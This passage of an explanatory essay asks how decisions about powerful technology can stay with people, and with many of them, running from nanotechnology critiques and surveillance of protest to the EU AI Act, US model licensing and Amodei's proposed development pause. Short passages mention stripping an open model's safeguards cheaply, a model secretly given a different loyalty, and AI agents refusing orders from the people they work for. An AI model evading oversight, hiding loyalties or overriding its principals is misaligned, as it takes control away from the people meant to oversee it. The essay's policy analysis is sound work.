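| Democracy, democratic | 2 |
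| Human rights | 2 |
| Public consultation | 0 |
| Governance | 0 |

Words about defence came up about once every two pages, and words about democracy about once every 200. These counts are decent evidence of what the participants were thinking about, but much weaker evidence of what they believed. The report could mention ethics 90 times and dismiss it each time. One part of the report dealt with national security, which would account for many of the 210 uses of defence words, and "war" is a much more common word than "governance". A long report on cancer treatment might not mention democracy either. The ETC Group admitted that its method was subjective and no substitute for reading the text. When it read the text, it found two participants who wanted to involve more people, one of whom suggested talking to groups like Greenpeace.

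The guest list is better evidence, and some of the proposals are more revealing still. Nobody came from civil society, and only two participants were disabled, although the workshop discussed ending disability at length. Two participants from the National Science Foundation wanted a science of "memes", units of culture that they compared to genes. They thought it could help with "challenges to American cultural supremacy", and they proposed a digital library of Islamic culture that would track how that culture evolves and divides. Another team proposed "The Communicator", which would monitor signs such as heartbeat and sweating and reveal a person's inner state to others. Memetics never became an established science, and only a few people proposed these ideas, but they did treat disagreement as something for officials to study and manage.

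### Improved and unimproved people

The workshop promised sharper minds and longer lives. The ETC Group expected the rich to get these enhancements first and the "improved" to then set the standard for everyone else. Pressure on the "unimproved" might start with employers who preferred enhanced applicants and eventually be written into law. The group asked whether self-improvement could become compulsory and so serve as an excuse to undermine civil liberties.

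The ETC Group's legal evidence was a set of 1999 US Supreme Court rulings. In one case, twin sisters with very poor eyesight applied to be pilots at United Airlines, which turned them down because they couldn't see well enough without glasses. The Court ruled that disability discrimination law did not protect the sisters, because they could see well with glasses and so were not disabled. The ETC Group took this to mean that nobody with a "correctable" impairment had protection. That somewhat overstated the ruling, since the Court was considering corrections that people actually used, and the sisters had not refused to wear glasses.

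Jim Thomas of the ETC Group took the argument further in The Ecologist, asking how long it would be "before democratic dissent is viewed as a correctable impairment as well". He pointed to an American court that had let prison officials forcibly medicate a condemned man to make him sane enough to execute.

The threat has a precedent in the Soviet Union, which treated political dissent as mental illness. In 1969 the authorities arrested General Petro Grigorenko, who had campaigned for the rights of the Crimean Tatars. Psychiatrists diagnosed a paranoid disorder with "reformist ideas", and the state kept him locked up until 1974, mostly in a psychiatric hospital. This required obedient doctors and courts that would not intervene, but no advanced technology. A device that could change a person's convictions would make such a state more dangerous, though it would still need the doctors and courts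 to cooperate.

So far the divide has not appeared in the form the group feared. Only a few dozen people, most of them paralysed, have advanced brain implants. The closest thing to an improved class in 2026 may be the staff of AI companies, who can use models that nobody else has. In 2008, after disability organisations campaigned for it, Congress overrode the disability rulings and told courts to disregard most corrections other than ordinary glasses when deciding who counts as disabled.

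### Claims of inevitability

Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2003 that a technology's promoters speak first and loudest, and often announce that the changes ahead are inevitable. People with doubts speak later, he said, and by then they seem to have no part to play, because inevitable changes leave nothing to negotiate. Winner quoted the motto of Chicago's 1933 World's Fair, "Science Finds--Industry Applies--Man Conforms."

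Winner's main counterexample was American nuclear power. Its planners avoided public discussion of cost, safety and waste. When these problems surfaced in the 1970s and 1980s, support collapsed and construction stopped. Winner thought construction might have stopped permanently, but two new reactors opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, so people can also reverse their rejection of a technology.

Winner (2003) wrote afterwards that no other witness had questioned the basic reasons for supporting nanotechnology over other national needs. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, told the committee that advanced nanotechnology "looks inexorable". Kurzweil said people would have to repeal capitalism to stop machines from becoming smaller and more intelligent. Yet the committee was considering a bill to fund nanotechnology research, and the law that followed in December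 authorised about $3.7 billion over four years.

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, found this contradiction throughout the enthusiasts' writing. They tell critics who want regulation that nobody can stop the technology, but when they want public money, friendlier laws or more public trust, they warn that it may not arrive without this support. The public has little reason to go out of its way to help a technology that really is inevitable, and it can refuse to help one that depends on its support.

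Enthusiasts can reply that the technology will be developed somewhere anyway, and that a country can only decide whether to share in the profits. Sparrow answered that each country's research is part of the world's, and that patent rules and public attitudes cross borders. This argument is more convincing for a large country than for a small one. According to figures in The Ecologist, the United States provided about a quarter of the world's government spending on nanotechnology in 2002, so an American refusal would have mattered far more than a Norwegian one.

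In *Talkin' 'Bout a (Nanotechnological) Revolution*, Sparrow (2008) argued that nanotechnology's promoters were talking much like revolutionaries whom most people would want stopped. Sparrow imagined a stranger on a television talk show announcing an inevitable revolution that will feed the poor and heal the planet, though some people will lose their jobs and a few may die. Nobody has elected the revolutionaries, who include executives of some of the world's largest companies.

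Comparing researchers to political revolutionaries is unfair in one respect, because revolutionaries usually seize the government, and with it the means of undoing what they have done, while researchers leave the government in place. It is also hard to hold a vote on a technology whose effects nobody can predict. But Sparrow's argument works well against people who claim to know the effects, because if they promise to transform everyone's life, they can hardly object when everyone wants a say.

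Sparrow also rejected the idea that shoppers have already given their consent. They choose among the products that companies offer, and an engineer at Apple has far more influence over the design of a music player than someone who buys one.

### What opposition needs

Suppose the farmers in the imaginary river basin want to reverse the program's decision to close their valves. They need to find out what the program did and why. They need enough privacy to plan a response before the authorities can punish them for it. They also need leverage, such as votes that officials want or crops that a city depends on. And the decision must still be reversible, which it won't be if the salmon are extinct or nobody remembers how to run the dam by hand.

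Concentrated technical power could weaken all four. The company that runs the program holds the records, and if it also runs the phone network, it can see who is talking to whom. If machines can grow the city's food, a farmers' strike has less effect. Weakening one can also undermine the others, since farmers who can vote and talk privately still can't oppose a decision they haven't heard about.

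### Information

In *The social impacts of nanotechnology*, Sparrow (2009) predicted that nanotechnology would be "invisible", meaning that people would use it without knowing it was there or what it did. This also describes the programs that rank posts or score benefit claims. People can't object to a rule if they don't know a machine has applied it to them. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, adds that economic trends in media and technology are further weakening sources of trustworthy information.

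Cheap technology has also exposed things that officials would have preferred to hide. In May 2020 the Minneapolis police announced that a man had died after a "medical incident". Darnella Frazier, who was 17, had used her phone to film an officer kneeling on the neck of the man, George Floyd. The video gave her no power over the police, but it meant they could no longer control the public account of his death. A jury later convicted the officer of murder.

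Governments can still cut off people's internet access. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. But restricting access can backfire. In September 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 social media and messaging platforms. Young people who were already angry about corruption protested in large numbers, and the prime minister resigned within a week. More than 70 people died in the unrest. Protesters then used the chat service Discord to debate who should lead an interim government, and the former chief justice they favoured became its leader.

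Fast organising doesn't guarantee success. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that about 65 per cent of nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 per cent did in the 2010s, when far more people had smartphones. Governments had probably learned to use the technology too, though Chenoweth also blamed the movements for relying too heavily on street protests and drawing smaller crowds relative to the population.

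### Privacy and protest

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester who was facing prison. The police found pictures of this online and detained him in the metro a week later. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used facial recognition to find him, and ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

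*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such systems reduce protest overall in China, which one case can't show. It combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. After unrest in an area, the local police bought more facial-recognition AI.

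The effect of the purchases on unrest was harder to measure because the police bought the most where they expected trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but doesn't depend on what the government does. MIT's *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* reports that weather favouring protest led to less unrest in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than it did elsewhere.

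Companies with police contracts also went on to produce more new software for both government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Beraja and colleagues found no detectable harm to AI companies without such contracts. These findings are evidence against the idea that repression will ruin a country's technology industry. In a companion paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese facial recognition in years when they had domestic unrest.

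The result about unrest is the best evidence for the critics' case, though it has weaknesses. The records of unrest came from news reports, so some protests may have gone unreported if journalists were more frightened in areas with many cameras. The police in those areas may also have become stricter in other ways. And the study covers a country where people can't vote out the officials who buy the cameras.

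A model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 helps explain how a little surveillance could have a large effect on protest. In a crowd of 100 people, one will protest whatever happens, a second will join if one other person is protesting, a third will join if two are, and so on, until all 100 are protesting. If a camera makes the second person slightly more cautious, so that this person waits for two others, nobody follows the first protester, although only one person's willingness has changed. Real crowds are less fragile, because many people are about equally brave. An arrest can also anger people into joining.

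Surveillance didn't prevent the Chinese protests of November 2022. After a fire killed ten people in Ürümqi, crowds in many cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns. The police later traced many of the protesters, partly through their phones. But the government dropped most of the restrictions in early December. The spread of the virus and the cost of lockdowns were also reasons to drop them.

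In March 2025 the parliament of Hungary, a European Union member, passed a law that allowed the police to ban Budapest's Pride march and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attendees could be fined up to 200,000 forints, about €500. By most estimates, at least 100,000 people marched that June, several times the usual number. The police later announced that they would not punish the marchers.

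A crowd of that size used to be fairly safe because the police couldn't identify everyone. If it took an officer an hour to put a name to each face, 100,000 faces would keep about 60 officers busy for a year. Software removes most of that work, so a government could fine a whole crowd much as it fines speeding drivers. The political risk of doing so still protected the marchers in Budapest, but that risk is much lower for a government that doesn't have to win elections.

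### Leverage

Sparrow (2009) thought that no regime could survive if the great majority withdrew their support, because rulers depend on soldiers and workers who can refuse to cooperate. But most movements never win over that many people, and Sparrow thought technology could make it harder for smaller movements to succeed.

The telephone industry shows how automation can weaken strikes. In April 1919 some 8,000 operators in New England went on strike, stopped most calls in five states and won a pay rise within a week. In August 1983 about 675,000 employees of the Bell telephone companies struck for three weeks. They also won a rise, but they could not stop most calls, because by then machines connected them and managers handled many of the rest.

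Employers sometimes automate partly to escape such pressure. Sarewitz and Woodhouse, in *Small Is Powerful*, argue that the mechanical cotton picker spread quickly across the American South because plantation owners feared the civil rights movement. The machine took away the work of millions of Black sharecroppers, and with it any leverage they had over the landowners. But many of them moved to northern cities, where they gained political leverage because they could vote, as most Black people in the South could not.

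Votes would matter less if AI removed people's economic leverage as well. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* warns that a growing concentration of wealth and power could reduce democracy to a façade. An elected government that depends on a few companies for revenue, software and defence might be able to change little besides its ministers.

Even the companies with the most advanced machines need land, water and electricity, and local people often have a say in who gets them. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, which cites a CNBC count. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

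These voters had everything the farmers in the river basin needed: they knew about the data centres, voted in secret, controlled something the companies wanted, and could act before construction. Their victories are strong evidence against the idea that people can only conform. But their complaints were mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution, and a local vote doesn't give anyone a say in what the machines do. A company that loses in one town can also try another, so local votes will constrain the industry only if a great many towns refuse.

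### A decision that is still open

Winner wanted Congress to ask the public about nanotechnology before its products reached the market. He proposed small panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much as courts choose juries, who would question experts and write advice. *Citizens panels and the nanotechnology bill in Congress* (Winner, 2003) records that the House passed a version of his proposal in May 2003. The final law suggested citizens' panels as one way to hold public discussions. In March 2008, a university centre with federal funding brought together 74 people in six states to discuss human enhancement, which was also the workshop's subject.

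The citizens consulted could recommend whatever they liked, but no agency had to act on it. Sparrow (2009) thought that such consultations fell well short of what citizens were owed, and that any proper process must include a real possibility of saying no.

Some French opponents of nanotechnology thought public consultation did more harm than good. Nanowerk's *The debate about converging technologies* (2008) described a mostly academic dispute, but mentioned protests in France, where a large nanotechnology centre had opened in Grenoble in 2006. When the French state organised 17 public meetings on nanotechnology in 2009 and 2010, protesters shouted down several of them, and the organisers cancelled others. The protesters' slogan was that to participate is to accept. They had a point, since the money and the buildings were already in place. But the research continued, and stopping the meetings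 also silenced people who might have agreed with the protesters.

The American data-centre votes worked better because they were binding and came before anyone depended on the results.

### Access instead of refusal

James Hughes, a sociologist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, thinks the critics' fear is reasonable but their conclusion is wrong. In a passage quoted in an online discussion of *Democratic Transhumanism* (2004), he argued that "left Luddism" confuses technologies with the power relations around them. He thinks that if only the rich can afford an enhancement, the remedy is to give it to everyone. In a 2009 interview published by his institute, he proposed doing this through universal healthcare, subsidies and the transfer of technology to poorer countries, with independent agencies to test for safety.

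This is a good answer to the fear of an unimproved class, because most people would prefer a cheap cure for memory loss to a ban on such a cure. But Winner told Congress that predictions of a new technology equalising wealth and opportunity had usually proved false. Hughes would partly agree, since he said that technologies only change the terrain on which people fight for equality. He told Vilaça, Karasinski and Rueda (2024), in *Technological progress, unemployment and universal basic income*, that the possible outcomes ranged from a surveillance state to complete privacy. He thought AI tools might strengthen workers' movements, but he was "not certain of the victory of the good".

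Access to a tool helps the opposition most when people can use it for their own purposes, as Frazier used her phone. Politicians in and out of power can use AI, and Schneier and Sanders report in *How American Political Campaigns Are Using AI* that it is fast becoming an essential tool of politics. AI may also help people to deliberate. In a 2024 Google DeepMind study, British volunteers debated public questions in small groups while a language model drafted statements that the whole group might support. They preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. Hughes's institute chose the study for discussion at its *AI Enabled Democracy* event. The model's advantage was modest, though, and whoever trains such a mediator could bias it.

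But people can have access to a machine, such as Instagram's ranking program, without having a say in how it works. Hughes has come to emphasize this more. *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, which he wrote after the 2024 US election, combines universal access with the breakup of monopolies and experiments in public ownership of the most powerful AI models.

How much governments could do about concentrated technical power depends partly on why it has become concentrated. Neff (2025), in *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, finds that AI itself tends towards centralisation. A 2026 book discussed in Tech Policy Press' *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship* instead attributes the concentration to three decades of under-regulation. If Neff is right, a government that broke up the AI companies might have to do so repeatedly. The high cost of training a leading model supports Neff's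 view, but the law can still determine which companies may buy rivals and which must share access.

Others argue that refusing a technology endangers freedom. Kurzweil told the 2003 hearing that giving up whole fields would drive them underground, into the hands of the least responsible people. The philosopher Max More went further in his reply to Joy, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, saying that giving them up would bring authoritarian control, but he left the argument for another essay. More's claim is plausible for something people could make secretly in a small laboratory, because enforcing a ban would require a lot of surveillance. It is much less plausible for data centres, which are hard to hide, and the towns that voted against them did so without authoritarian control.

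Hughes's position is weakest on changing the brain. In the 2009 interview, he suggested encouraging people to root out their racism and desire to dominate others, now that scientists were finding the sources of these drives. He meant this to be voluntary, and few people would defend either trait. But a government that offered such a treatment would have to define the desire to dominate, and it might attribute that desire to political opponents trying to replace it.

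## What could keep control with people, and with many of them?

Anyone with enough power to restrain the machines could also misuse it. A remedy for the blue goo concern therefore has to keep decisions with people rather than machines, and with many people rather than a few. These goals can conflict. If one official could shut down every data centre in a country, the machines would be under human control, but that official would have great power over everyone else. Letting everyone run a powerful model at home would spread power among many people, but nobody could then switch off all the machines.

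### Giving up some research

Joy (2000) thought defensive shields were too dangerous and saw only one realistic alternative, "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. His main example was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The weapons would have taken enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then have copied them easily. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

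Joy expected it to be harder to check that people had given up research on genes, nanotechnology and robots than to detect atomic tests, whose radioactivity inspectors could measure. A forbidden experiment in a commercial laboratory may look like a permitted one. He proposed inspecting laboratories and cyberspace on an unprecedented scale. Scientists would also take an oath and have to report violations, even if they suffered greatly for it. He admitted that people would strongly resist the loss of privacy and freedom.

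Joy's example was weaker than he suggested. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history. The chemical weapons treaty does have inspectors, and by July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that member countries had declared. But most of the technologies Joy feared have many peaceful uses, unlike nerve gas.

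Kurzweil (2000) shared Joy's fears in his reply, *Promise and Peril*, but thought that nobody could give up a whole field such as nanotechnology, because it comes from countless separate projects to make things smaller. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers would agree never to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, and might also ban self-copying machines that carry their own instructions. In a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each machine would have to get its instructions from a secure central server.

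Merkle's server would work very well for keeping control with people, since they could stop the copying by turning it off. But it would do badly at spreading that control among many people, because whoever ran the server would control every such machine in the world. Kurzweil also wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, so people would lose some privacy even under his narrower version.

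### The moratorium and the convention

In *The Big Down*, the ETC Group called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials while the world assessed their effects. Greenpeace wanted a similar pause for nanoparticles, not a ban, until researchers understood the hazards, as it explained in Semiconductor Digest's *Without a reality check, claims of nanotech’s benefits are a con* (2003). It also wanted manufacturers to supply the evidence of safety, though it conceded that nobody can prove the absence of a hazard.

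Much of the industry's reply was about gray goo. The ETC Group reported that Mark Modzelewski, director of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a lobby group, compared precise work with atoms to assembling a wristwatch in heavy gloves with every part soaked in glue. His point was fair for self-copying robots but didn't apply to the particles that companies were already putting in sunscreens. The chemist Vicki Colvin gave the industry a better reason to be careful when she told Congress in 2003 that businesses that rush to adopt new materials can face ruinous liability claims a decade later.

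No government adopted a general moratorium, but the European Union later did some of what the campaigners wanted. Since 2013 it has made cosmetics companies label nanoscale ingredients. In 2022 it banned food makers from using titanium dioxide, a white pigment that contains nanoparticles, because its experts could not rule out damage to DNA.

The ETC Group's more ambitious idea was an International Convention on the Evaluation of New Technologies (ICENT). Its report *The Little Big Down* (2004) proposed an international body with a mandate to "track, evaluate and accept or reject new technologies and their products". Prasad's *NGO for UN life sciences technology evaluation body* (2004) reports that Mooney wanted such a body to keep "socially irresponsible technologies", such as inheritable genetic modification, off the market.

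A body that could reject any technology anywhere would have more power than any company ETC Group criticised, and those companies would have a strong incentive to try to capture it. The group's later design, in *The Case for Technology Assessment* (2012), was much milder. The convention's governing body would only advise governments, with help from working groups that drew on many kinds of experience. Citizens would run their own regional monitoring groups and a "Technopedia" that worked like Wikipedia. This design would spread influence more widely but include no power to block a technology.

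The United Nations has moved slowly, and only towards giving advice. In 1993 it closed its centre on transnational corporations and moved its technology centre to Geneva with almost no budget. Soon afterwards the US Congress shut its Office of Technology Assessment, which had cost $22 million a year, according to Common Dreams' *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us--Revisited*. In 2015 developing countries overcame opposition from Japan, the United States and Britain and won a Technology Facilitation Mechanism. According to the ETC Group, this consisted of an annual forum, a website and a team from UN agencies that would work with ten outside representatives, all funded from existing budgets.

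The ETC Group (2019) was still asking for a proper mechanism for evaluating new technologies. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development agency, reported that the General Assembly has since encouraged everyone "to explore ways and means" of assessing them. The Assembly went further on AI in August 2025, when it created a 40-member scientific panel to report every year. The panel's reports can describe the risks but may not prescribe what governments should do.

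### Europe's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act puts the first test into law for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, reverse its decisions, stop it safely, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

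None of this applies yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to the Data Protection Report (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking that systems comply.

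When the duty starts, it may not change much at the benefits agency described earlier, because staff there can already reverse any decision. Article 14 requires oversight to match the risk but doesn't specify how many decisions people must review. Telling reviewers about over-reliance doesn't eliminate it, either. Specialists quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warned against treating human oversight as a panacea, partly because people often can't see how a model reached its result.

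The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each checker independently accepts one false match in five, the pair accepts only one in 25. But the second checker adds very little if both defer to the machine. Member states can waive the rule for policing, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and the Act doesn't cover military or national security systems.

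Article 14 does much less to keep control with many people, because the overseers usually work for whoever runs the system. The farmers in the imaginary river basin would not get a stop button. Another article gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions about them, but it excludes systems that run infrastructure such as the water supply.

### Testing and licensing in the United States

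In the United States, the question in 2026 was whether officials should approve the strongest models before release. A presidential order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly imposed no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

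*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that this amounts to licensing in practice. That seems right, because a company that has seen a rival lose its best products for nearly three weeks will probably not treat the framework as voluntary. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) similarly wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill to license models would in effect formalise the government's current approach.

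Informal licensing leaves people in charge, but very few of them. In November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. If a published law sets the conditions for a licence, a company can argue in court that it met them. Without such a law, it has to guess what officials want, which might include obedience as well as safety. The same government had already punished Anthropic for refusing some military work.

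By early December members of Congress had proposed three main bills to replace this arrangement, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Distinctive power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
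| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would help most with the first test. Its regulator could require companies to keep meaningful human oversight of AI development, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through actions nobody intended. Its main drawback is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

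Those emergency orders are also the draft's main weakness on the second test, because a president can dismiss the commerce secretary at will. A president who wanted loyal machines could threaten to halt a company that refused to build them. All three bills would at least leave stronger state laws in force. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, an earlier House draft would have overridden for three years state rules on how companies build models.

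Spreading the power to judge models among several evaluators can also improve the judgments. Suppose an evaluator recognises a dangerous model 70 per cent of the time and wrongly blocks a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If five such evaluators work independently and the majority decides, they catch 84 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly block fewer than 1 per cent of the safe ones. Anyone trying to corrupt the result would have to win over three evaluators instead of one. But most of this advantage disappears if all five use the same tests or depend on the same funder.

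### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law on 30 November that would apply only to frontier AI companies. They would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

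The most original part is a speed limit. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic already waits 14 days with its new models. Even if all the other work took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year, compared with 26 under the 14-day rule. The longer wait would give people time to study each model before it influenced its successor, time they would otherwise lack according to the argument about gradual loss of control.

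David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He had made the charge in more detail in September, after Amodei's first essay on the subject, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI were the most advanced developers and so could slow down without anyone's permission. He also accused them of wanting to form a cartel and have friendly evaluators police their competitors, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026).

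Anthropic then slowed down a little by postponing the training of its next model for at least six weeks. But Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) noted. One company's restraint therefore doesn't slow its rivals, which is Amodei's best reason for wanting a law.

Some details of the plan also count against the charge of capture. It exempts smaller companies, lets states set stricter rules and leaves AI companies open to lawsuits. A company seeking a monopoly probably wouldn't ask for any of these. The charge is stronger for the evaluators. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as one, for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. An inspector paid by the company it inspects has a reason to be lenient. Congress could remove that reason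 by taxing the frontier companies and letting the regulator choose and pay the evaluators.

The regulator itself would still be a concern. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had the opposite worry about the first essay, that the industry would end up policing itself. Both can be right, because a regulator that relies on the companies for expertise and takes orders from the president could serve either of them.

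Others think the plan is far too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban companies from developing AI that can match or exceed human abilities, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This is Joy's relinquishment applied to AI, and it would be easier to enforce than his version because inspectors can find a giant data centre more easily than a small laboratory. It would also keep such AI from every would-be elite in the country. Amodei, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), objects that stopping would give up great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. An American ban would not solve the second problem unless China agreed to one too.

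### The Manchester Compact

On the day Amodei published his plan, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

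The G20 is a sensible place to seek the compact, because both the United States and China belong to it. But it works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding, so the compact will probably require only what the least willing member accepts. Governments would also find it easier to agree that "humans" must keep control than to agree which humans. A dictator who personally commanded every machine in the country could sign the compact in good faith. Disclosure and independent checks would do more to keep control with many people, provided that the public could read the results.

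The compact could also delay AI rules in Britain. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter (December 2026), although a parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September.

### Spreading the machines

All these measures try to restrain whoever has the strongest machines, but another approach is to let more people have them. Companies own most of the large AI clusters, so some governments have begun to build their own. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four public-private "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. A month later, xAI's cluster, the largest in the study by Pilz and colleagues, already had 200,000 chips.

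Public computing is therefore expensive, and it may still come second to what companies have. It would still let universities check companies' claims and train models for unprofitable purposes. Whether it spreads power depends on who decides what runs on the chips. If a minister decides, the government gains another source of computing power. An independent board that had to give a share of the computing time to researchers, local governments and opposition parties would be much better at spreading power.

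Governments could instead buy shares in AI companies for their citizens. Norway's oil fund already owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. Owning AI shares would give people an income if machines took their jobs, but they might have as little say in how the companies are run as Anthropic's ordinary shareholders do. The public would need voting shares or seats on the board to share control as well as profit.

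Open models are a cheaper way to spread power, but the developer can't take back a model once it's released. One bill before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their advanced systems, which they can't do for copies on other people's computers. Users can also train away a model's safeguards. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues did this to one of Meta's open models for less than $200. The two tests conflict most sharply here, because the same freedom protects both newspapers from governments and criminals from the police.

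### Spreading the decisions

People can also share in decisions about machines they don't own. In *Inclusive and deliberative forms of TA as a counterweight to corporate dominance*, Wakeford (2022) told a UN forum on behalf of the ETC Group that companies often push untested technologies onto the market, supported by states afraid of falling behind. He proposed countering this with technology assessment (TA) in which a wide range of people deliberate together.

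Ireland has shown how such a process can lead to a binding decision. In 2016 and 2017 a citizens' assembly of 99 people, chosen to resemble the population, heard evidence on the country's constitutional ban on abortion and recommended changing it. In a referendum in May 2018, 66 per cent of voters chose to repeal the ban. Voters don't always approve proposals that began in an assembly. In March 2024 they rejected two constitutional amendments that had grown out of another assembly's recommendations.

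An assembly followed by a vote passes both tests better than any regulator does, but it is slow. The Irish process took about a year and a half, and AI agents improve so fast that an assembly trying to approve individual models would always be out of date. It would be better suited to lasting questions, such as whether a machine may ever fire a weapon at a crowd or which public services must be able to run without AI. Whoever chose the questions and the expert witnesses would also have a lot of influence.

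The last proposal puts the limit in the machines themselves. In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argued that developers should design AI agents to obey the law and refuse illegal orders, even from the people they work for. If this worked, it would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers and officials have given, because a leader could still command an army of machines but could not use it to close parliament illegally.

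A machine that refuses an order, however, has to decide what the law is, which takes that decision away from people. When President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea, his soldiers had less than three hours to decide whether to obey, while the Constitutional Court took four months to settle the matter. Developers could make this easier by telling machines to follow court rulings and, until a court has ruled, to avoid anything irreversible, such as arresting legislators. But a leader with a compliant parliament could make repression legal first, and the machines would then enforce it. An inspector would also still have to check that nobody had secretly given the model a different loyalty.

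### The two tests together

Some of these proposals would work better together. A regulator that can halt a model is less dangerous if courts can quickly review its orders, states can keep their own rules and several evaluators publish what they find. Each check also slows the regulator down, which matters most in the emergencies that the power to halt a model is meant for.

| Proposal | Does it keep decisions with people? | Does it keep them with many people? | Main cost |
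|---|---|---|---|
| Relinquishing a technology | Yes, if inspectors can enforce it | Depends on who runs the inspections | Lost benefits and privacy |
| World body that can reject technologies | Yes | Partly, since governments would share one veto | A single mistake or capture affects everyone |
| Article 14 | Formally, but reviewers often defer | Hardly, since the overseers work for the operator | Paying for review that may not work |
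| Federal power to block models | Yes | Only with strong outside checks | A president could misuse it |
| Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait | Yes, it gives people time | Not by itself | Lost speed, and perhaps a lost lead |
| Manchester Compact | In principle | Among governments, but not necessarily within them | It may delay binding laws |
| Public computing | Little effect | Yes, if access is independent | Billions in public money |
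| Open models | No, since nobody can recall them | Yes, among those who have chips | Misuse |
| Citizens' assembly and binding vote | Yes | Yes | Too slow for individual models |
| Law-following machines | Partly, since the machine interprets the law | Yes, while courts and elections stay free | Wrong refusals, and obedience to bad laws |
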